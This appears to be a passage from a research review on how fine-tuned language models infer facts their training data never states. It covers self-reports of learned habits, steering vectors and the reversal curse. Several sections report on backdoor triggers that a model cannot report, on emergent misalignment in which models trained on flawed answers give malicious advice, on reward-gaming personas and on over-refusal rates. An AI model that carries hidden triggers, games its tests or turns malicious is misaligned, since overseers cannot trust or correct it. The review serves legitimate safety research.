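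*Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett and colleagues, gives evidence against the simpler explanation that models just associate risky choices with the word "risky". They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights. In a choice between flats, for instance, the weights might determine how much rent counts compared with size. The models then reported their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports. A general word association can't explain accurate reports of random numbers, so these models must have drawn on something they had learned about their own decisions.

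In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later tested whether other models could describe habits they had learned in fine-tuning. Training only a very small set of added weights was enough to produce this ability, and a single steering vector could reproduce most of the effect. However, the ability did not appear in every case, and the models represented it separately for each task, so a model that can describe one habit may be unable to describe another.

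Models in 2026 are still weak at a broader version of this test. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions such as whether a certain change to a prompt would change their final answer. The models had some skill but made systematic mistakes on simple questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, improved the overall scores of three families of open models, with some benefit on tasks left out of the training. Zeng and colleagues doubt that the improvement consistently came from special access to the models' own decision process.

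### From answers back to the chatbot

*Out-of-Context Abduction* tests a different kind of inference, from behaviour to a description. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson invented or borrowed three chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, but no examples of its answers. They then put sample answers in the prompt, as if the model had given them, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

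Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, such as from a wet lawn to rain. Here, the model sees German answers and has to recall which chatbot would have produced them. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers, but this is less impressive given that it did so 49% of the time with no sample answers. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing answers full of words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. The models were better at describing the behaviour in the samples, but they could do that from the prompt alone.

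Axolotl's name takes more tokens to write than Pangolin's, which may have made it harder to produce. Imran and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why the models also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'.

In a second experiment, the researchers also trained on the sample answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds of 50 answers each, raising the share of words in those answers that begin with a vowel from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. A model that had already learned the descriptions reached an average of 50% in its own answers after four rounds, while an otherwise identical model without the descriptions needed all seven. The descriptions therefore apparently helped GPT-4o learn the behaviour, although no sample mentioned Axolotl. GPT-4o mini showed no such benefit.

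What the model called itself was less stable than its behaviour. It called itself Axolotl more often after the first two rounds of training on the samples, then less and less often, and by the sixth round less often than before the first. Each new round of training may have overwritten some of what the model had learned earlier. The experiment also covered only one chatbot, because neither of the others has a behaviour that can increase gradually.

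These results don't fit neatly into the four categories. The training data states that Pangolin answers in German, and the model uses that fact in the opposite direction, from the behaviour to the name, rather than inferring an unstated general fact. This is more than rewording but less than extension in the sense of the Red and Blue test.

### From thousands of examples to the whole web

The experiments with hidden cities and functions show that a model trained by gradient descent can learn facts its training documents don't state. GPT-3.5 was never trained to identify City 50337, but it could do so after learning to predict distances. Pretraining also uses gradient descent, so the same thing could in principle happen there.

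But the evidence in the fine-tuning data was unusually concentrated. One document in five concerned City 50337, and each function had about 5,000 relevant examples. In a web corpus, evidence for a hidden fact might make up one document in a million, in many styles and surrounded by unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues note that this could make the inference harder, although the variety might help, as it did with the shortcut that Kawata and colleagues studied. Treutlein and colleagues did not test how few examples would be enough.

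The fine-tuned models also had less to learn than a model in pretraining. GPT-3.5 already had the concepts of Paris and of adding 14, and could already use them in text. Fine-tuning had to connect a new name to an existing concept, and the answers about countries and food could then come from earlier training. A model early in pretraining has no concept of Paris to connect a name to. Fine-tuning GPT-4 on the Red and Blue corpus would raise the same difficulty, because GPT-4 already has a concept of permanence.

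Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge from scattered training documents, because this would require much more complex inferences than their simple tasks, and models were unreliable even on those. But that conclusion was about the models of the time, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which is a reason to repeat the tests on current models before relying on the conclusion.

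## What changes inside the model when it infers such a fact?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a hidden fact while changing very little inside it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on hidden cities, functions and risky choices with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They found that training often did little more than add one fixed direction to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token. They suggest that this direction points towards a concept the model already had, in which case a model can learn to state a fact found in no document without forming a new concept.

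### What the add-on computes

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Part of an ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. With the add-on, it computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x.

Training changes only the matrices A and B, while α is a fixed scaling factor. A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the rank of the add-on, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. If W has 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights. An add-on of rank 64 contains 1.28 million, and one of rank 1 contains only 20,000.

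At rank 1, the add-on can only push the output along a single line, because A reduces every input to one number and B is a single column. The input affects only how far the push goes and which way along the line. At rank 64, which Wang, Engels and colleagues used, the push could point in quite different directions for different inputs. A steering vector is simpler than either, because it is one fixed list of numbers added to the activations whatever the input is.

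### Is the push always the same?

To find out what a rank-64 add-on had learned, the researchers put it in a single layer and compared that layer's output with and without it. They did this for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. The 40 differences form 780 pairs. The researchers compared these pairs for three of the four tasks, and in each, nearly every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The add-on therefore shifted the layer's output along almost the same line for both texts.

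Cosine similarity ignores length, and the comparison also ignored sign, so this result alone doesn't show that the push was constant in strength. The researchers therefore averaged the add-on's contributions into one vector and replaced the add-on with it. The model could still answer questions about the function 3x + 2, though less reliably than with the add-on.

The researchers also trained a steering vector from scratch, with every weight in Gemma frozen. The vector did as well as the add-on or better on questions unlike the training data in the tasks about risky choices, cities and functions. A vector for a layer with 4,000 outputs has only 4,000 numbers, which can't hold a procedure for writing Python or a list of Japanese dishes. The frozen network must therefore have supplied everything except the link to the right concept.

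*Interim Research Report*, an earlier account of the risk experiment by some of the same researchers, reports that this took a dataset of only 288 multiple-choice questions. One question offered a choice between a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that would get either 1,000 or none. With an add-on covering all layers, the model chose the intended option on about 97% of the questions held out of training. A vector trained at layer 22 did better on these questions than an add-on at that layer.

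The same vector changed both the model's choices and its description of itself. When the researchers added the vector to one layer at a time, it affected both at roughly the same layers, which suggests that both depend on a shared representation of risk. A commenter pointed out that self-description might still require another mechanism, and the researchers agreed that their evidence wasn't conclusive.

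Bozoukov and colleagues extended the test to other models and habits. Besides training models to make risky choices, they trained models to write insecure code and to play a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word without saying it itself. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model identified its own habit or secret word.

| Habit | Rank-1 add-on in one layer | Vector extracted from it | Vector trained alone |
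|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 85 | 76 | 87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 56 | 53 | 61 |

The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks. A rank-1 add-on can only push along one line, so extracting that line only tests whether the strength of the push can also be constant. For insecure code, making it constant apparently caused some loss. The last column is more informative because its vector was obtained without using the add-on.

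### What the vector points towards

One way to interpret a vector is to compare it with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. For the add-on trained on safe choices, Wang, Engels and colleagues found that the closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Kannada, along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". In the earlier report, the tokens furthest from the safety vector included "thrilling" and "exhilarating". No option in the training questions was labelled as cautious, so this is good evidence that the vector learned in training represents a general concept of caution.

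The evidence is much weaker for the other tasks. The closest tokens to the vector for Tokyo were fragments such as "teger" and "arrer", which have no connection to Japan. The safety vectors that the researchers trained directly were also harder to interpret than those they extracted from the add-on. At layer 22, the two kinds of safety vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

If a model had a single direction for London, one could also calculate it without training by subtracting the model's activations for "City 12345" from its activations for "London". Adding this difference works in early layers. But the vectors found by training had little similarity to the calculated ones, or even to each other when the researchers repeated the training from different random starts. Many directions can apparently have the same effect on later layers. This is compatible with the model having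 an existing concept of London, but training doesn't simply recover the direction that the word "London" normally produces.

A vector can also improve performance without representing any concept relevant to the task. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve models' reasoning. These vectors achieved a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The last-layer vector worked mostly by making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely at the start of an answer. So when a steering vector improves performance, we can conclude that a small change is enough, but we can't tell from this what the change represents.

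### Where the account fits less well

The experiments on Gemma were easier than the originals in one respect. Each add-on had to learn about only one hidden city or function, so it could push every text towards, say, Tokyo and still predict its training data. GPT-3.5 learned five cities in one run and 19 functions in another. Applying the same push everywhere can't distinguish City 50337 from the other four cities, so the model would need a separate vector for each name, added only where that name appears. Wang, Engels and colleagues added their trained vectors only at the code name for these two tasks, which shows that this could work, but not that GPT-3.5 learned to do it. OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service changes the weights.

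The choice of layer mattered too. For risky choices, an add-on at any layer from about 20 to 30 did as well as add-ons at every layer. For the function 3x + 2, the second layer worked best, and for Tokyo, only layers 14 to 16 worked well. Add-ons at every layer failed almost completely on the test questions for functions and cities, probably because they overfitted the training data. Gemma's weights thus allowed a solution that generalises, but training with add-ons at every layer didn't always reach it.

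The remaining task was a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model learned to take risks if the trigger was in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. Adding a constant vector to the last token before the answer reproduced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples, which is surprising because the vector is the same with or without the trigger. The researchers suspect that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it draws information about risk from the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original model's attention queries, which help determine which earlier text a token draws information from, the trigger stopped working.

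However, the model could not report that it had a backdoor. In the earlier account, the untrained model claimed to have one at least as often as the trained models did. One commenter suggested that training a model to play safe might also teach it to deny having a backdoor, since hidden triggers sound unsafe. The ordinary add-on also failed at this, so the result doesn't show whether an add-on can learn facts that a steering vector can't.

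Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for different habits had almost nothing in common. Within one model, the similarities between vectors for risky choices and for insecure code ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Applying a vector for one habit to questions about the other produced the relevant self-description only 10–22% of the time. Apparently, each vector brings out one habit, which the model then describes using its ordinary ability to answer questions.

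### How much one name can hold

Training only a name's embedding is an even stricter test than training a steering vector in a middle layer, because the change has no effect unless the name appears. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only their embeddings. The training data was yes-or-no questions about relations between the new tokens, such as whether a < b, whether a = b, or whether one set lies inside another. They then asked the models about relations that followed from the training data but weren't in it.

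The first version gave the models only the minimum needed to work out the answers. For ten tokens in order, this was the nine comparisons between neighbours, all of them true. Llama then classified comparisons between tokens further apart, such as a < c, correctly at least 97% of the time. But it had learned to treat the relation as true whatever the tokens, so it also marked nearly every reversed comparison as true, with an accuracy of 1%, and usually marked a token as smaller than itself.

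The second version added examples of other properties of each relation, including false comparisons. Average accuracy over all the relations was 65% for Llama and 60% for Mistral, against a baseline of 49%. When Llama had to infer that one token was smaller than another, its accuracy rose from 61% for tokens two places apart to 90% for tokens nine places apart. When Llama was given the training facts in its prompt instead of being trained on them, it scored below 40% at every distance.

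The improvement with distance makes sense if each embedding stores a rough position on a scale, because errors in position then matter most for neighbours. People are similarly slower to compare 5 with 6 than 1 with 9. The improvement would be hard to explain if the model chained comparisons, since a < j would take more steps than a < c. When Shaki and colleagues averaged the embeddings from ten training runs, the tokens lay along a curve much like the one Llama's embeddings form for the numbers 0 to 99, though the pattern wasn't visible in any single run.

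The model could produce part of this result in a simpler way. The first token in the order is never larger than another, and the last is never smaller, so the model could learn "small" and "large" for the tokens at the ends without learning the order of the middle ones. That would also make distant pairs easier. On either explanation, the embeddings contain facts about particular tokens, and the understanding of what "smaller than" implies comes from the frozen network.

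Descriptions of behaviour can fit into one embedding as well. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added an invented word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding on 2,100 examples. Each prompt asked for the kind of answer the new word named, and the answers showed what the word meant by being, for instance, short, flattering or wrong. Across seven such meanings, using the word in a new prompt moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its default to the behaviour in the training examples.

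Gemma could also describe the new words, although none of the examples defined them. Replacing a word with Gemma's own description of it produced 83% of the intended change on average. The figure was only 32% for a word meaning "use the word *like* a lot", although the word itself worked fully. Gemma listed "lack" as one synonym for its one-sentence word. People don't use "lack" to mean this, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16. An embedding can thus hold a meaning that the model applies correctly but can't put into ordinary English, which is another reason to test extension and statement separately.

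### Is this reasoning?

Before these experiments on steering vectors, a reader of *Connecting the Dots* proposed much the same explanation in an online discussion of the paper. A pretrained model can already work with the function x − 176, the reader argued, so something inside it must represent that function. At first, an unfamiliar function name very slightly activates this representation and all others. Each training step strengthens the name's connection to whichever representation improves the predictions, until the name reliably activates x − 176. The later layers can then write the definition or invert the function, which they learned to do in pretraining. On this view, the results are unsurprising, and it is doubtful that they should be called "reasoning" unless a model reasons whenever it produces a token.

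One of the paper's authors agreed that the results could be explained along these lines but added that the models were much more reliable at predicting their training data than at stating the hidden fact. If training only connected a name to a concept, a model that reliably predicts its training data should also reliably state the fact.

For each model and function, the researchers later compared accuracy on inputs outside the training range with accuracy in writing the function's definition, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model, trained on 1.75x, was accurate within the range but gave definitions such as 2x and 3.5x. Arithmetic mistakes could explain some of the mismatch, but it still suggests that GPT-3.5 had partly learned to produce the right outputs without connecting the function's name to a definition it could state.

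The objection also leaves the most interesting part of the result in place. No single document identifies Paris, so the connection to Paris has to come from many documents together. If v is the vector that training attaches to the name, then in plain gradient descent with one document per step, its final value is

v = v₀ − η Σ gₜ,

where v₀ is the starting vector, η the learning rate and gₜ the gradient of the loss on document t. Pushes towards Paris accumulate because Paris fits all the distances, while pushes towards other places partly cancel. The ideal learner also combines evidence by addition, if one takes the logarithms of the ratios by which it multiplies its odds.

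Whether this sum counts as reasoning depends mostly on the definition. Evans's definition requires a conclusion that takes reasoning to reach, and a person with a map would have to reason to work out the location of Paris. It doesn't require the network to follow the same steps as that person. "Inference" describes what the experiments found without suggesting such steps.

### Selecting a concept or forming one

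If training only has to connect a name to a concept, it can select any fact the model can already represent, including facts the model has never seen stated. For example, a model can discuss Gandalf as a Martian pirate by combining familiar concepts. To test whether a model can represent a hidden fact, researchers can state the fact in the prompt before fine-tuning and ask the test questions. If the model answers correctly, fine-tuning only needs to produce a similar internal state without the prompt.

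Evidence from another kind of fine-tuning also points to selection. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that start to behave badly on many subjects after training on bad examples in one. The models' activations on the test questions before this training could predict how badly they would answer afterwards. We would expect this if training amplifies existing tendencies, but it doesn't prove what caused the behaviour.

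Training won't necessarily select a fact just because the model can represent it. GPT-3.5 could surely have applied x + 5 if a prompt had stated the rule, yet after fine-tuning it never defined that function correctly. Selection also can't explain where the concepts came from. Every experiment in this section started from a pretrained model. Some trained only a vector or an embedding, so the network couldn't have formed a new rule in its other weights.

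Fine-tuning can do more than select among features a model already has. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a small network with random inputs, that fine-tuning can add a feature absent from pretraining while keeping the old ones intact. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of features already learned, whereas it does for a network learning everything from scratch. The proof doesn't show that any of the language models above formed a new feature. Another reader of *Connecting the Dots* worried that this could happen gradually, with each inferred pattern becoming a building block for the next, but none of these experiments tested for that.

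A pretrained model probably learns the rule in the Red and Blue corpus by selecting a concept it already has. Fine-tuning could connect "Red" and "Blue" to its concept of permanent traits, which might bring other beliefs with it, as Paris brought French food. The model might then say that colours are inherited or that people have them from birth, although the corpus contains no evidence for either. Such answers would be a sign that the model had used an existing concept rather than built the rule from the documents.

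A model trained from scratch on the corpus has no earlier learning to draw on, so its weights have to develop some way of treating a colour as lasting and a home as temporary. The steering-vector account doesn't explain how they would, but the method Shaki and colleagues used could show whether they had. After training, an experimenter could freeze the model, add "Tomas Lind" as a new token and train only its embedding on one document, which says that he was Blue and lived in Carrow when he left school. The experimenter would then ask for his colour and his town at sixty, without giving either in the prompt. If the model is confident about "Blue" but not about "Carrow", the difference must come from the frozen weights, because the document treats both facts alike. The experimenter would need to train the embedding from several random starting points, since different embeddings can fit one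 document equally well. This test would also avoid the untrained embeddings that made Cacioli's new nouns almost indistinguishable.

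## Why does a model sometimes infer the wrong general fact?

Even an ideal learner infers the wrong general fact when its training data leaves out the exceptions. A partly trained network can also be wrong about exceptions, and further training corrects these errors. Other errors have different causes. A model may link two unrelated facts, extend a conclusion to cases it doesn't fit, or fail to draw a conclusion that follows from its training data.

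### True and false links from the same training

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models on facts about invented people. In one dataset, the training text gives everyone's city but the language of only a fifth of the people. Within that fifth, everyone who lives in Paris speaks French, and each of four other cities has its own language. The researchers asked the models what language the remaining people speak. No sentence in the fine-tuning text says that Parisians speak French, although that fact was surely in the models' pretraining data.

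Four other datasets have the same structure, but their pairings are arbitrary. One shuffles the languages, so that everyone in Paris might speak Japanese. The others pair countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with kinds of music. The table gives the average rank of the paired answer among ten candidates, where 0 means it was always the most probable.

| Model | City and language (true) | City and language (shuffled) | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
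|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Guessing among all ten candidates would give an average rank of 4.5, but half of the candidates are the wrong kind of answer, such as a city when the question asks for a language. A model that had learned only to name some language would average 2.0, so that is the fairer baseline. Seventeen of the 20 results for arbitrary pairings are below 2.0, a few only slightly. The models therefore learned most of the arbitrary links too, with as few as four people per pairing, though less reliably than the true one. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the true link's agreement with what the models already knew.

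### Why the link carries over to new names

Huang and colleagues explain this with a proof about a one-layer transformer. As a smaller example, suppose the training text says that Marie and Paul both live in Paris and that Marie speaks French, but doesn't mention Paul's language. Each number in the table is the network's score for an answer relative to the other answers.

| | Marie | Paul |
|---|---|---|
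| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | x |

Suppose training fixes the three known scores at 1. No training sentence involves x, so its value depends on which possible solution gradient descent tends to reach.

If the network stored each score as a separate weight, gradient descent would favour the solution with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0. The network would then fit its training data perfectly but make no prediction about Paul's language.

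A transformer computes these scores by multiplying two matrices of weights, and gradient descent then favours small weights in both factors. This amounts to minimising the nuclear norm of the table, which is the sum of its singular values (the strengths of its modes, as in the earlier table of animals and plants). For x up to 1, the square of the nuclear norm is

(x − 1)² + 4,

which is smallest at x = 1. Paul then gets the same score for French as Marie. At this value the table has rank 1, meaning that one number per row multiplied by one number per column reproduces all of it. Any other value needs a second mode.

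If we replace "Speaks French" with "Codes in Java", the table of numbers stays the same, so x is again 1 and the network predicts that Paul codes in Java. The calculation doesn't depend on whether living in Paris could cause the second trait.

The score is lower when fewer people have both facts. If the training text gives the second fact for m people in each city and omits it for k others, the same calculation gives x = √(m/k), capped at 1. With m = 4 and k = 16, x is 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove that the score in their model is at least this large. The proof assumes a simplified, fixed attention pattern, and nobody has extended it to the large models in the first table. Huang and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on facts about 80 people, with both facts given for only a quarter of them. Both networks fitted the training data, but only the one with two factors predicted the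 missing facts. The two can represent the same functions, so the difference comes from how they learn, as it did between the one-layer and two-layer networks that Saxe and colleagues compared.

The paper calls the arbitrary links hallucinations, which seems too harsh. In the invented data, every Parisian whose programming language is given codes in Java, and the researchers scored "Java" as the right answer for the other Parisians. An ideal learner would also infer the link. With five cities and four people in each, the data are about 800 billion times as probable under a one-to-one rule as they would be if each person chose independently among five languages. A learner that started with odds of a million to one against such a rule would end with odds of about 800,000 to one in favour.

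But with only one person per city, the same calculation favours the rule by just 26 to 1, and that learner would still be almost certain the match was a coincidence. The network's score depends on the ratio of m to k, not on the number of people, so x is the same for one person with both facts and four without as it is for four with and sixteen without. The network in the proof also has no way to treat "speaks French" as more plausible than "codes in Java", though pretrained models apparently do so to some extent. In the Red and Blue corpus, such a network could generalise from a single Red baker to all bakers being Red.

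### From insecure code to general malice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse such requests while behaving worse in open-ended conversation.

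Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, then tested it on 44 unrelated questions. Wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

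Training examples of flawed code fit several general facts about the assistant. It might write flawed code, give bad answers on every subject, or wish people harm. All three predict the flawed code, so the code alone gives no reason to choose the broadest fact. A preference for that fact must come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the source of this misalignment using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many separate features. They built it from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text and looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. Ten of the 2.1 million features controlled misalignment most strongly. They named one of these the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed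 them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did something similar with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text connected to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. In fiction, a character who does one kind of harm usually does others, so a model could have learned that bad traits go together.

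*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier training to behave well. If so, the model infers nothing about the assistant's character. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The steering results also count against erosion as the whole explanation, because adding a vector leaves the original weights intact. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created them. Erosion could still contribute in some models.

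The spread to other subjects is uneven from question to question, as Zhang and colleagues confirm, but it is regular in other respects, which suggests that it is not just noise from damaged models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. After a probit transformation of the percentages, the rate in one field predicted the rate in another along a roughly straight line, and different models often shared the same line. The fit was weaker when the researchers predicted a model's rates from a line fitted to the other four, with a median R² of 0.67. Some models also departed from the line. After training on advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3 carried much less of its unsafe behaviour over to medical questions than the other models did.

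Mukherjee and colleagues also show that the same data can lead to a narrower conclusion. When they trained only the last three layers, bad medical advice spread less to other subjects than when they trained only the first three. For example, the slope of the line from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. The training documents alone therefore don't determine how broad the conclusion is. Changing the training schedule seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules on one narrow dataset and found no run that fitted the data as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

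The role a model is assigned during training also affects how broadly it generalizes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model to game its measure of success while it plays a role such as "Competitor". The behaviour mostly stayed within that role. When the researchers first trained the model to answer ordinary text in that role as the default assistant would, the gap in this behaviour inside and outside the role shrank from 34.6 points to 2.0.

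Another criticism is that most of the training sets are artificial, with thousands of bad answers written by a model. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this criticism. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

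However, released models do over-generalise from ordinary training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a search for prompts that lead models to use a learned behaviour in the wrong context. In the tests for wrongly triggered refusals, five of the seven models failed at least 97% of the time, even across reworded versions of the prompts, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 1% of the time. The researchers picked these prompts because they caused failures, so the rates do not reflect everyday use.

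### Old bird names and favourite teams

A model can draw a conclusion that is too broad but not malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then acted in general as if it lived in the 19th century, but that the effect was much weaker in open models.

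Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. Each request began with a user's name, and only "Michael" received old bird names. After training on 600 examples of Michael's requests and the old names given in reply, Qwen showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael's general questions. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice made the same requests and received still-current names from the same book. The rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma when Michael asked, but stayed low when other people did.

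An inability to adopt the persona therefore doesn't explain the weak effect in open models. With only old names in the training data, a model can fit the data by learning to answer any request for birds with old names. The examples with modern names rule this out. The requests are the same except for the user's name, so Michael's name becomes the best predictor of whether the answer uses old or modern names. The added examples are good evidence that Michael gets old bird names, but no evidence that he should get Victorian answers to questions about other topics.

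The 19th-century persona is still an understandable conclusion, because most people who used those bird names lived then. Researchers can't always predict what a model will conclude from such associations, as *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, introduced earlier, shows. Its author, Owen Terry, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy was trained on fewer than 100 examples, none of which mentioned politics. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and registered nine political questions in advance, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

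Both models moved away from the original, but they did not split as expected. They gave similar answers on most questions, with no overall lean. They supported both abortion and the right to bear arms more than the original did. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always answered 9. When asked to explain an unusual rating, the models sometimes justified it, sometimes replied with nonsense and sometimes contradicted it. In one such contradiction, the explanation for a 1 was that the answer should have been a 9.

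The two models learned about different regions, so what they share can't come from the politics of either one. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denies having any. Fine-tuning may also have made them less coherent, so that part of the shift is noise. Training a third copy to name a favourite colour would help separate these explanations from any effect of sport. The negative result is also limited, because it comes from one model and one choice of training settings, and a longer or differently worded dataset might still produce the split.

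### Conclusions that follow but do not appear

Models also fail to draw conclusions that follow with certainty from their training data. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They worded each fact in 30 ways but always kept the name and description in the same order. The table shows how often the largest model answered new questions correctly.

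| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was asked who directed the film, it gave "Daphne Barrington" no higher a probability than a random name from the dataset. Changing the model size or training settings didn't help, and neither did using a much larger dataset.

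The training data also stated facts about other people in both orders, in separate documents. These documents support a high-level fact that none of them states: a description that follows a name can also come before it. A learner that applied this overhypothesis to Daphne Barrington would have passed the test. Berglund and colleagues describe the result as a failure to learn how facts appear in text, as well as a failure of logic. GPT-4 can easily make the same reversal if the fact is in its prompt.

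The likely cause is left-to-right prediction, as in the family experiments of Zhu and colleagues. When a text gives the name before the description, no training step rewards predicting the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. After learning facts with the name first, Llama got none of the reversed questions right, while GLM, whose training involves filling gaps in a text as well as continuing it, got about 80% right. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

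Evidence from real facts is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the 1,000 celebrities tested, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had produced in the first, which favored the first direction. Text about celebrities probably also mentions "Tom Cruise's mother" much more often than it introduces him as his mother's son.

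### The same facts in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt (only an eighth of it for the largest datasets), then asked the same questions. When asked about the invented celebrities from the reversal study, the model was right nearly every time with the facts in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning.

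Choosing at random among the four names would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question. It had learned a general pattern about which names appear as answers, not about who did what.

A richer dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with invented words replacing the real ones so that the model couldn't rely on pretraining. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better for reversals and for deductions that combine two facts. Neither method did well on categories about which the articles gave a single fact. This is like being told only that a robin is a bird and having to infer everything else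 about robins. The case of Tomas Lind, who is mentioned only once, is similar. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the failure here, because putting the articles in the prompt barely helped.

Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than prompting for inferring hidden cities and functions. Their result probably differs from that of Lampinen and colleagues because the tasks differ. Inferring a hidden city or function required combining many weak pieces of evidence, which suits gradient descent. Reversing a fact takes one statement and one step of logic. A model can carry out that step when the statement is in its prompt, but no training step requires it. The two studies also used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues tested only one.

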